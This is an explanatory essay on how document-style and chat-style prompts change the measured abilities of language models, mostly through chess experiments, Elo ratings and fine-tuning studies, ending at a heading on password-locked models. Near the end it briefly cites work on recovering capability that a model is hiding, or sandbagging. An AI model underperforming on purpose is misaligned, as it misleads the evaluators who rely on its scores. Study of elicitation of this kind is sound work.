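# How document-style and chat-style prompts change the measured capability of language models

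## Document prompts, chat prompts and what a score measures

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To find out what a model can do, evaluators give it a set of questions and count how many of its continuations are right. This score depends on both the model and how the evaluator presents the questions. For example, an evaluator can present a chess position as a half-finished game record or as a user's message asking for a move, and a programming exercise as the top of a source file or as a request in a chat window. In *document framing*, the task is the start of a text that the model continues, while in *chat framing* it is a user's message that the model answers in the role of an assistant. Scores under the two framings can differ a lot, in either direction, so an evaluator who tries only one may misjudge what the model can do.

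### Base models and chat-tuned models

Language models do not work on letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, chunks from a fixed vocabulary that are often words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. Given the tokens so far, the model puts a probability on every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model picks one (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole continuation c₁, …, cₙ after a prompt p is therefore a product of single steps:

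P(c₁, …, cₙ | p) = P(c₁ | p) × P(c₂ | p, c₁) × … × P(cₙ | p, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁)

Developers first train the network on a huge body of text, adjusting it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a *base model*, which only continues text, even when that text is a question. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a prompt that asks for France's capital. Instead of answering, a base model might write the same question about Germany, because lists of questions are an ordinary kind of document. Lambert also shows two models' real outputs for the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, and Tülu 3 405B, which has had the later training, both produced the right answer, George W.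 Bush. The base model's output then ran on into the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders, while Tülu 3's gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

A *chat-tuned model* is a base model trained further to answer as an assistant in a conversation. The first stage of that training still uses next-token prediction, but on example conversations, and it counts only the assistant's words so that the model learns to write replies and not users' questions. Later stages reward whole replies that people prefer, or answers that a program can check. In an exercise that Lambert sets for readers, a small base model called OLMo 2 1B at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives short answers and stops. Such brief training presumably teaches the model few new facts about the world and mostly changes how it responds to a question.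 The later stages, however, can make a model much better at mathematics or code, so a chat-tuned model may have abilities that its base model lacks.

### One question as four strings

A chat-tuned model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models. The conversation that a user sees on a screen becomes a single string before the model receives it. Here is one question in four forms, with ⏎ for a line break and the special markers described in words:

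| Form | String the model receives |
|---|---|
| Sentence to complete | The capital of France is |
| Question and answer | Question: What is the capital of France? ⏎ Answer: |
| Few-shot document | Question: What is the capital of Italy? ⏎ Answer: Rome ⏎ ⏎ Question: What is the capital of Japan? ⏎ Answer: Tokyo ⏎ ⏎ Question: What is the capital of France? ⏎ Answer: |
| Chat template | (marker that opens a turn) user ⏎ What is the capital of France? (marker that closes the turn) ⏎ (marker that opens a turn) assistant ⏎ |

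Everything above the last row is document framing and uses only ordinary characters. A *pretraining-native format* is a layout in which the same kind of task often appears in the pretraining text. A *few-shot prompt* puts some solved examples before the real question to establish what the task is and what an answer should look like. Evaluators commonly use three to eight examples, sometimes more.

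The *chat template* is the fixed set of markers and role labels that turns a conversation into one string. Many templates also put a system message first, with instructions from whoever runs the service. The markers are usually special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for this purpose, and the model learns their meaning during chat tuning. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model can therefore have incompatible markers. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, and warns that using the wrong markers makes such models drastically worse.

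In the table, the chat version ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, although some templates have no such marker and avoid this problem. Evaluators can also write the first words of the assistant's reply, which the model then continues as it would a document prompt. Hugging Face calls this prefilling.

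A stray space at the end of a prompt can harm a model's output as much as a missing marker. Tokenizers for English normally attach a space to the word that follows it, so " Paris", with its space, is one token and the natural continuation of "The capital of France is". If the prompt has a space after "is", it ends in a separate space token, and the model has to continue with "Paris" without a space. That sequence hardly ever appears in training, because the tokenizer would have joined the space to the word. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, measured the effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", the model gave the token for "one" a probability of 0.98. Although GPT-2 still knew the proverb, adding one space to the prompt lowered the probability of "one" to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the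 most probable continuation began with "ills".

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a range of recent models to repeat a sentence and supplied part of the repetition, cut at the end of a word or punctuation mark but in the middle of a token. Accuracy fell by 60% to 95% compared with a cut at a token boundary, and larger models were often worse. The problem does not arise in English prose if the prompt ends in a complete word with no space after it. It is harder to avoid in code because, in six of the seven tokenizers that Xu and colleagues examined, at least half of the punctuation marks end inside a longer token. A prompt that stops after a closing bracket can therefore make a model worse at predicting the colon that belongs next. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes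 how the lm-eval package handles the simplest case, a trailing space, by moving the space from the prompt into the answer string.

### GPT-3 and the first document prompts

The idea that a prompt's layout can hide a model's ability goes back to the first users of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 was a base model with no chat format, so users learned to write the opening of a document whose natural continuation would contain what they wanted. In *GPT 3*, a long essay of experiments, Gwern Branwen (2020) advised readers to imagine that a person had already written the desired text and to ask how it would begin. To get a simple summary, a prompt could start with a second grader asking what a passage means.

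In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) measured how prompt format affects French-to-English translation, using BLEU, which scores the overlap between a translation and a reference version. On Curie, a GPT-3 variant that they took to have 13 billion parameters, OpenAI's prompt format scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A bare text that labelled the source sentence "French:" and ended with "English:" scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one solved example lowered the score to 27.6. From the outputs, they concluded that the model was treating the example as an earlier part of the same story. They argued that few-shot examples mostly help a model locate a task it has already learned, and teach it little.

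The evidence for that is rather thin. It comes from one language pair, and on the smaller Babbage model the bare prompt scored 23.5, below the 25.1 of OpenAI's ten-example prompt. OpenAI's published figure for the 13-billion model with 64 examples, 38.3, is also higher than any score Reynolds and McDonell obtained. Their experiment establishes only that the score OpenAI had reported without examples was too low, since changing the layout alone raised it.

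### The score and its parts

Some notation helps here. Let m be a model and T a task, consisting of N questions xᵢ with reference answers yᵢ. Let f be a format, a rule that turns a question x into the string f(x). The score is

S(m, T, f) = (1/N) Σᵢ E[ r(m(f(xᵢ)), yᵢ) ]

Here m(f(xᵢ)) is the model's continuation, and r is the scoring rule, which gives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. E averages over the random choice of tokens. The *format gap* between f₁ and f₂ is S(m, T, f₁) − S(m, T, f₂), with the model, questions and scoring rule held fixed. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, uses very similar notation and reports each model's maximum and average scores over several prompts.

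A format gap does not reveal its own cause. The model may not have taken up the intended task, or it may have done the task badly, or it may have done it well in a form that the scorer failed to recognise. If the scorer never accepts a wrong answer, the score is the product of three rates:

S = P(task attempted) × P(answer right, if attempted) × P(answer accepted, if right)

Suppose that under one format a model attempts 60% of the questions, gets 80% of those right, and the scorer accepts 90% of the right answers. The score is 43%. A clearer layout that brings the attempts to 100% and changes nothing else raises the score to 72%, even though the model is no better at the task.

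GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task. When Reynolds and McDonell used OpenAI's prompt without examples, the model often wrote another French sentence or a row of underscores, like the blank on a worksheet. They recommended that benchmarks report scores with and without these failures, which still seems like good advice.

A prompt's format can also change how well the model works out its answer. If the first token of the reply has to be the answer, the model must reach it in a single pass through the network, without writing out intermediate steps. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that this partly explained why GPT-3 barely beat guessing on some sections of a large multiple-choice test.

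Many scorers recognize an answer by searching the reply for a set phrase or a letter in brackets, and they count a correct answer in any other form as wrong. Lambert warns that formatting choices can lower a model's score from 60% to near zero.

### Why a score is a lower bound

Take a model's ability on a task to be the highest score that any format could bring out, and call it A(m, T). Then for any set F of formats that an evaluator has tried, and any f in that set,

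S(m, T, f) ≤ max over F of S(m, T, ·) ≤ A(m, T)

Each score is a lower bound on ability. The best score across the tested formats is a tighter bound, because testing another format can raise it but never lower it. The scores don't give an upper bound, since nobody can try every format. Branwen made this point in the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Arram Sabeti (2020) likewise concluded in *GPT-3*, a blog post on fiction prompts, that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work.

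*Elicitation* means getting a model to show the ability it has, through prompts, examples, tools or further training. *Under-elicitation* means doing this poorly and so reporting too low a score. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) apply the lower-bound argument to safety testing in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They cite a benchmark of software vulnerabilities on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new setup from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt. The setup changed much more than the prompt's layout, so the increase is not a format gap, but it shows how far a score can fall below a model's ability. Failure is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability, though very little if it comes from one awkward prompt. It should count for more if twenty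 sensible and varied prompts all fail.

Success can also mislead in two situations, the first of which is luck. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random averages 25 correct answers and gets more than 30 right in about one run out of ten. The inequality above holds for expected scores but not for every measured score, and choosing the best of many formats also favors lucky runs. Even the expected score of 25 is no sign of ability, so the guessing rate has to be subtracted before a score is used to measure ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability only if the model's probability of solving it is high enough to rule out lucky guesses.

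A model can also answer benchmark questions from memory. The questions are on public web pages, and developers collect training text from the web. A model that was trained on a question together with its answer can reproduce the answer without being able to do the task. Document-style prompts deserve particular suspicion because a prompt that looks like the original page is presumably the most likely to elicit the memorized answer.

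Some papers define capability by consistent performance rather than by the maximum score. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when the *average* score over a range of prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It calls a capability "latent" if only the right prompt or some other intervention can bring it out. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise looks for a stable pattern over many similar test items, because a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or a parsing error. The better definition depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone worried about what a determined user could get out of a model needs the maximum, while the average is more useful to a company that wants to know how its product will behave for customers who type whatever comes to mind.

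Comparisons between models need extra care under either definition. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) ran 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrases of each instruction, and found that the choice of template changed both the models' absolute scores and how they compared with one another. If a shared format suits one model but not another, the less capable model may score higher, because each score is only a lower bound on ability.

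## Chess: game records compared with conversation

The best-known difference between prompt formats comes from chess. In September 2023, users discovered that one of OpenAI's models played like a good club player when they gave it the written record of a game to continue. OpenAI's chat-tuned models, including the more advanced GPT-4, received the game as chat messages and kept making illegal moves. Chess is easy to test because a program can check every move against the rules, and games against engines of adjustable strength can measure how well a model plays. But the first comparisons changed both the model and the prompt, so they could not show how much the prompt mattered.

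### How a chess game looks as text

Portable Game Notation (PGN) is the standard text format for recording chess games. Header lines in square brackets give the event, the players, their ratings and the result. The numbered moves follow in standard algebraic notation (SAN), which names the piece and the square it moves to. Nf3 means a knight moves to f3, while a pawn move such as e4 gives only the square. Online databases hold huge numbers of PGN games, so PGN is the obvious choice for a chess prompt that resembles pretraining data.

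Two other notations appear in the experiments. Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation writes a move as its start and end squares, and Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) describes a single position. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) gives the same short opening in all three:

| Notation | The opening |
|---|---|
| PGN | `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3` |
| UCI | `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3` |
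| FEN | `rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2` |

The FEN string describes the board row by row from Black's side, with lowercase letters for black pieces, capitals for white pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move, the castling rights, any possible en passant capture and two move counters. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) defines a function G that maps any legal list of moves to exactly one FEN position. G has no inverse, because different games can reach the same position, so a model given only the FEN lacks the game's move history. A model given only the moves has to work out where the pieces stand.

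### The two prompts

Attention centred on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model that continued a plain string and had no chat template. OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions, so it wasn't strictly a base model. In a Twitter thread, Slatton (2023) described giving it a prompt in the style of a grandmaster's PGN record and typing in the replies of Stockfish, a free chess engine with adjustable levels. The model beat level 4, which Slatton put at a rating of 1700, lost respectably to level 5, and never tried an illegal move. Slatton had earlier failed to get GPT-4 to a rating of 1000 through chat, despite long instructions, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning. Slatton advised keeping the prompt close to a pure list of moves. Carlini, a security researcher, also found in casual games that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could win, while GPT-4 couldn't get through a whole game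 without a few illegal moves.

Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, turned these anecdotes into an experiment. Completion models received a game record, and chat-tuned models received messages:

| Part of the prompt | Game record | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first move | Header lines, including `[White "Carlsen, Magnus"]`, `[Result "1-0"]` and `[WhiteElo "2885"]` | A system message with the instruction to play as a top grandmaster and to answer in PGN |
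| The game so far | `1. d4 d5 2. Qd3 Nf6 3. Nf3` | Five separate messages, containing `1. d4`, `1... d5`, `2. Qd3`, `2... Nf6` and `3. Nf3` |
| What the model writes | The next move in the record | A reply containing its move |

The moves are the same in both columns, but in Acher's example of the chat prompt, both players' moves are assigned to the user role, so the conversation contains no earlier moves by the assistant. A more typical conversation might have produced a different score.

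### Acher's 878 games

Acher collected 878 games by the post's own breakdown (its summary gives 858) on a budget of $100. The opponents were Stockfish 16, at levels with estimated ratings from 1300 to 2000, and an engine that picks a legal move at random. The ratings are Elo ratings, which turn game results into a single number. A player rated R who faces an opponent rated R′ has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

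E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

A player should score 50% on average against an equal opponent and about 91% against one rated 400 points lower. In the results against Stockfish below, "illegal" means that the game ended because the model wrote something other than a legal move.

| Model | Prompt | Games | Illegal games | Elo, all games | Elo, legal games only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Game record | 439 | 70 (16%) | 1696 | 1743 |
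| GPT-4 | Messages | 94 | 30 (32%) | 1305 | 1371 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Messages | 30 | 28 (93%) | – | – |

The chat-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo lost both games in which it made only legal moves, so Acher gave it no rating. Acher settled on a rating of 1750 ± 50 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because its rating was higher when the software always picked the most probable token. With more random sampling, its rating across all games dropped from 1742 to 1519.

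In 49 of the 70 illegal games, the model wrote "1-0", the PGN notation for a win by White, instead of a move, and in four more it wrote the first part of that. Nearly all of these came when the model was playing Black. Acher checked 48 of the final positions with Stockfish and found 19 with a forced checkmate, 25 with a large advantage for the other side, and only four that were unclear. The header in Acher's prompt already contained the line `[Result "1-0"]`, so a model that continued the document faithfully would be expected to end it that way once White was winning. This may explain the output better than resignation does, but Acher didn't try a header without a result, so it remains a guess. Other failures also came from how games are written down, such as starting a comment in curly brackets or promoting a pawn without naming the new piece. Without all these cases, only 1.4% of the games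 contained an illegal move.

Almost all of GPT-4's illegal outputs were real violations of the rules. They made up 0.66% of its moves, about one in 150, but a game against Stockfish lasted 48 moves on average, and one illegal output was enough to lose it.

Acher also tested some simple explanations for the completion model's success. Changing the names, event and ratings in the header made no real difference (1752 against 1742), so the success did not depend on naming Magnus Carlsen. The model also made only two illegal moves in 73 games that began with ten random moves, so it was not just reciting familiar openings. An older completion model, text-davinci-003, made illegal moves in 72 of 73 games when prompted with a game record, which suggests that a document prompt does not help much if the model has not learned to play.

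Acher seems to overstate the results in calling them the first solid evidence that chat training makes GPT worse at chess. GPT-4 is not a chat-tuned version of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much chess was in each model's training data. The prompts also differed. Acher's program completed GPT-4's unfinished promotions and extracted its moves from longer replies, but did not correct the completion model's mistakes. This help cannot explain the gap because it went to GPT-4, the weaker player, but the other differences can. GPT-4's rating is also uncertain because it is based on 4.5 points from 94 games.

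### The same model under two prompts

*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, compares two ways of playing chess with ChatGPT-3.5. The author played some games by giving the model a special prompt and then sending the full list of moves at every turn, and played others through ordinary conversation.

When given the full list of moves, ChatGPT-3.5 checkmated the author on move 19, after the author deliberately played a bizarre opening, and checkmated Stockfish's level 1 on move 22. Against level 2, it was two queens and a rook ahead when it tried to capture its own queen on move 33. Against level 3, it tried to move a rook through its own pawn on move 20. In ordinary conversation, it could not produce a legal move by move 8 against the author and by move 14 against level 1. The author suggests that the full list looks more like the game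 records in the training data, which are rarely split between two speakers.

This is better evidence about format than Acher's table, but it comes from only six games with ChatGPT-3.5, and the special prompt changed the instructions as well as the list of moves. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4, which played legally for a long time without the special prompt and checkmated the author in 24 moves while chatting.

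In November 2024 a pseudonymous blogger, Dynomight, examined the question again with a wider range of models. *Rauno's Shortform* summarizes the first test, in which 13 models played Stockfish at its lowest setting. Every model got the same query, according to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024). Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. The Llama, Qwen, Command R and Gemma models listed in Best of AI's *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* (2024) all did poorly, and these families showed no comparable gap between base and chat-tuned models.

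Dynomight offered four explanations:

1. Large enough base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability.
2. OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
3. Some transformer architectures (the network designs behind these models) suit chess better than others.
4. Different types of training data compete, so a model learns chess well only if chess makes up a large enough share of its data.

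The poor play of the open base models counts against the first explanation, but perhaps not by much. A reply to Rauno pointed out that Dynomight had given these models an instruction-style prompt, which is not how evaluators normally test a base model. If a bare game record had worked better, the test would have underestimated them. The models were sensitive to layout. Dynomight reported that they played much worse if the prompt ended in a space after the move number, which is the token problem that Vieira and colleagues measured in GPT-2. Dynomight also gave OpenAI's models up to ten tries at a legal move and picked one at random if they all failed, so those results are weak evidence of how often the models tried illegal moves.

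A week later Dynomight tried to improve the play of GPT-4o, a chat-tuned model, by changing its prompts. Willison (2024) reports that the best results were almost as good as those of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and that most of the improvement came from two changes. One was to include three examples of a list of moves with the expected answer, and the other was to have the model repeat all the earlier moves before giving a new one. Repeating the moves puts a game record inside the assistant's reply, so the text just before the new move looks much like a PGN file.

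The GPT-4o result is the strongest evidence here that format matters, because a chat-tuned model's score rose without retraining. It also makes the strong form of the first explanation hard to defend, because a better prompt could not restore an ability that tuning had destroyed. The improvement could come from the familiar layout or from repeating the moves, which gives the model more steps of computation before it has to choose. Dynomight also tried some fine-tuning, and *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* found that a gap between two kinds of chess prompt persisted even after fine-tuning ChatGPT-3.5.

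### Chess in the pretraining data

OpenAI reported in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper on training strong models with the help of weaker ones, that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only games with players rated 1800 or higher. This bears on the second and fourth explanations.

In the same appendix, OpenAI's researchers describe testing models on chess puzzles, where the task is to find the best move in a given position. Puzzle collections usually supply the position, but to follow the pretraining format, the researchers converted each one into the list of moves that led to it. One sample prompt lists the moves through White's 22nd and ends with "22...", where the right continuation is Qxc1+. Larger models solved more of these puzzles even before any training on them.

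Willison thinks the selected games explain why no other developer's model had shown any talent for chess by late 2024. That is plausible, but confirming it would require similar disclosures from the other developers. The data can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4 was trained on these games and still played badly under Acher's chat prompt. A model probably needs both enough chess in its training data to learn the game and a prompt similar enough to that data to elicit the ability. The 1800 threshold is also close to the measured strength of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, as one might expect if the model imitates the players in its data, although OpenAI's statement is about GPT-4.

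Alternatively, OpenAI may have trained for chess specifically, perhaps because of a chess test that, according to a reply in Slatton's thread, someone had added to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months earlier. Only the timing supports this explanation.

### Board positions and lists of moves

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes FEN, which gives the board position, as the record of a state, and PGN, which lists the moves, as the record of a process that a reader has to replay to find the current position. *ChessArena* (2025), a chess benchmark, uses FEN for that reason. In its tests, models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could read the pieces off a FEN string quite accurately but still played weakly.

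*ChessQA* (2025) argues that FEN, PGN and UCI are so common online that language models have almost certainly seen all three. But they may have seen very different amounts of each. In a comment on the LessWrong post, its author reported that GPT-3.5 had trouble keeping a correct FEN string from the start of a game and made its first illegal move on move 7. That is earlier than in any of the games with the full list of moves.

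The most direct comparison of notations is in an appendix to *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They trained two small base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on chess puzzles, with rewards for good moves. Giving the position as FEN, PGN or both made little difference. The notation for the moves mattered much more, and the models learned with SAN but did substantially worse with UCI. Hwang and colleagues suspect that SAN is far more common in pretraining data, which would fit the familiarity explanation.

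Hwang and colleagues' result on FEN and PGN may not carry over to stronger models. When they gave the untrained models a FEN string and one to five moves and asked for the resulting position, the models got none right. A model that cannot follow the board in either notation is unlikely to do better with one than the other. The prompts also listed all the legal moves, and without that list the models learned nothing useful. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) cites an experiment with a different result, in which models solved substantially more puzzles when the prompt contained the full PGN history as well as the FEN.

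A developer can also make FEN familiar through training. Hwang and colleagues mention ChessLLM, a language model that works from FEN positions and was fine-tuned on complete games. It reached a rating of 1788 with up to ten attempts at a move.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, can reconstruct the board in that working, so they should depend less on a prompt layout that makes the next move easy to produce. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested models playing as Black against an opponent that moved at random. In the standard set-up, the model saw no record of the game. It used tools to get the board in Unicode chess symbols, get the legal moves, and make its move. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and other models won 0.7%. Of the other models' games, 71.9% ended because the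 model failed to follow the instructions for choosing an action.

A November 2024 version of GPT-4o won one of 30 games in this set-up and drew 27. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won 44 of its 45 legal games against Acher's random engine, and Dynomight had brought GPT-4o close to that model's level against Stockfish. These experiments differ in more than prompt format, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Still, someone who saw only the tool-based result would have badly underestimated GPT-4o at chess.

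Kolasani and colleagues also varied the format for two reasoning models, both at their low setting for reasoning effort. The scores are percentages, with a draw counting as half a win:

| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board in plain text characters | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Board as FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Standard, with earlier moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, no tools for them | 71.7 | 96.7 |
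| The same, with earlier moves added | 66.7 | 95.0 |
| No way to ask for the legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |

Each figure comes from 30 games, so a score near 73% has a standard error of up to eight points, and many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The 22-point gain for o4-mini from FEN is probably real, but Grok 3 Mini gained almost nothing from the same change. Adding the earlier moves, which helped ChatGPT-3.5 a lot, had no clear benefit for either model. Removing the legal moves sharply lowered Grok 3 Mini's score but may have raised o4-mini's. No single format was best, and any of several simplifications brought o4-mini's score close to the maximum.

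All of these comparisons use chat prompts. They show how reasoning models respond to different notations in a conversation, but not how the same models would play if they could continue a bare PGN file.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger tournament in which the model gets both the position in FEN and the full game history in PGN at each turn, and must reply with a move in SAN. It gets no list of legal moves and loses after four failed attempts. Each pair of models played 40 games. Among the models available in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a rating of 1325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview (1297), o3 (1009) and GPT-5.2 (933). Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 236, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 0.

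The best models no longer had trouble making legal moves. The top Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten, mostly after the opening. So some 2026 models still lost track of the game even when given the board and the move history. The tournament used only one format, so it can't show whether another would have helped them.

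### Why the ratings do not line up

Gemini 3 Pro's rating of 1325 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's 1750 do not show that models have become worse at chess, because the ratings come from different pools of players. The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every player in a pool changes none of its predictions. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fixed their scale by giving the weakest model a rating of 0, so 1325 is meaningful only relative to other ratings in their pool. For example, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 316 points above o3, which means it should score about 86% against o3.

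Other studies set the rating scale differently. Acher used estimated ratings for Stockfish's levels and warned that Lichess ratings tend to be higher than those of the international chess federation. Kolasani and colleagues used the Dragon engine, whose levels correspond roughly to Chess.com ratings, and rated o3 at 758 with low reasoning effort. Game Arena rated the same model at 1009 with its default setting. The two studies differ in their prompts, opponents and zero points, so the 251-point difference does not measure the effect of prompt format.

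A fair comparison would have every model play the same opponents under the same conditions. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) tests chess programs written by AI agents this way, against a fixed panel that includes three levels of Stockfish. To measure the gap between formats, one could enter each model in such a pool twice, once with a game-record prompt and once with a chat prompt. Neither Game Arena nor the ratings by Kolasani and colleagues include gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so they don't show whether today's reasoning models would beat it.

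## Whether fine-tuning removes the difference

Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of one task. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted way to recover an ability that a model is hiding. An evaluator picks a reasonable format, trains the model on good answers in that format, and treats the resulting score as roughly the best that anyone could get without using many more resources. This assumes that training makes up for a poor choice of format. On this assumption, a model that can already play chess should need only a few training examples to use that ability with any clear description of a game.

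The assumption can be stated as a prediction. Let m₁ be the model m after training in format f₁, and m₂ the same model after equivalent training in f₂. If format no longer matters, then

D = S(m₁, T, f₁) − S(m₂, T, f₂)

should be close to zero. D is not a format gap in the strict sense, because training has produced two different models. It is still the quantity that matters to an evaluator who plans to fine-tune under one format and ignore the rest.

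### Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on chess

The LessWrong study *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, which now has the title *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), found a case where D was not close to zero. The researchers used gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat-tuned model that had made illegal moves in 28 of Acher's 30 games. They wrote two families of prompts for it:

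- *Whole-game prompts* put all the moves so far in a single user message, such as `1. e4 e5 2. Nc3`. A system message told the model to act as a chess tutor and suggest the next move.
- *Move-by-move prompts* split the same game into a user message with `e4`, an assistant message with `e5` and a user message with `Nc3`. Some versions numbered White's moves, and one replaced the notation with phrases like "pawn to e4".

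Both families use chat framing, but a whole-game prompt puts something close to a PGN record inside the chat message. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the completion model, received a bare PGN document, so the study doesn't compare document and chat framing on one model.

The test positions came from about 6,000 human games on Lichess, 500 games between different levels of Stockfish 16, and 300 games by OpenAI's models. The researchers stopped each game at a random point and asked for the next move. Their main measure was the illegal-move rate, the share of positions in which the model proposed a move that the rules forbid. They also measured regret:

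regret = V(a\*) − V(a)

Here a is the model's move, a\* is Stockfish's move, and V is Stockfish's evaluation of the resulting position for the player who moved. Regret is the weaker measure in this study because it was noisier and is defined only for legal moves. The researchers therefore compared models only on positions where every model had played a legal move, which excludes many of the positions where the models were most likely to go wrong.

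Before fine-tuning, the chat-tuned model's illegal-move rate ranged from about 5% to just over 25% among the prompts that nearly always produced valid notation. When gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct continued a PGN record, it made illegal moves in about 0.1% of positions as White and 0.25% as Black. But with the best prompts, the chat-tuned model's regret was too close to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's to distinguish them with confidence, so the chat-tuned model's main problem was apparently keeping track of legal moves.

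In the whole-game prompt, repeating the instruction after the moves helped a lot, while adding three examples of the output format made the model much worse. One example, `aRxd3#`, is not valid notation (the piece letter should come first), which may be partly why. Removing the request to play at a 2000 rating made little difference, as did telling the model that it was playing White, although this was false in half of the positions. Move-by-move prompts led to more illegal moves and worse play than whole-game prompts, but at this stage they didn't look like a separate problem.

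The researchers then fine-tuned the model separately under each prompt with best-of-N training, in which a model learns from the best of several sampled answers. The differences among whole-game prompts largely disappeared. The move-by-move models formed a second cluster with a higher illegal-move rate and, less clearly, higher regret.

The choice of moves showed the same split. The five models trained on whole-game prompts agreed with one another more than any other group did. The trained move-by-move models agreed with them less often than the untrained model did when given a whole-game prompt, so training had apparently not led the move-by-move models to play the same way. None of the fine-tuned models matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's low rate of illegal moves, but that comparison is between different models as well as different formats.

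### Objections to the chess study

In the comments, a co-author of the work on password-locked models described below questioned whether the researchers had trained the model enough. The post doesn't give the number of training samples or the value of N, and it doesn't report a search over learning rates and epochs (passes through the training data). The training was strong enough to bring the whole-game prompts to similar performance. But the post has no learning curve, and the move-by-move models might have caught up if they had been trained on ten times as much data.

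The same commenter suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a very light version of LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Outsiders can't check this for GPT-3.5. The commenter suggested training a new model on half chess and half web text, which would allow experiments on all of its weights and provide evidence that the study can't.

Fine-tuning results also vary from run to run, and the commenter asked whether there had been only one run per prompt. This objection is weaker, because random variation would be unlikely to separate the models so neatly by layout.

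The objection about scope is harder to answer. GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge amount of chess in exactly this notation, which might make it unusually bad at chess in any other layout. One model and one game can't show whether the same thing happens elsewhere, so the commenter called the original title an overstatement and proposed the narrower one that the post now has. A second commenter agreed, and added that carelessly chosen training settings can spoil a fine-tuning run in any format. On this view, serious effort on fine-tuning may still reveal more of a model's capability than the same effort on prompts, even if no single run gives an upper bound.

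Other chess experiments do little to settle the question of scope. Hwang and colleagues trained open models on 19,200 positions and found no measurable improvement from replacing their FEN and SAN prompts with full PGN histories or UCI moves. But those models knew little chess before training, and even the better ones levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of puzzles. First training them on 1,000 worked explanations from OpenAI's o3 did not raise that limit. The results therefore can't show whether training closes a gap between formats in a model that already plays well.

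Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ChessLLM to play from FEN positions, and it became a decent player in a format with no move history. But training on that scale may have taught it chess as well as the format, in which case its rating is weak evidence of what the model could do before fine-tuning.

### Password-locked models

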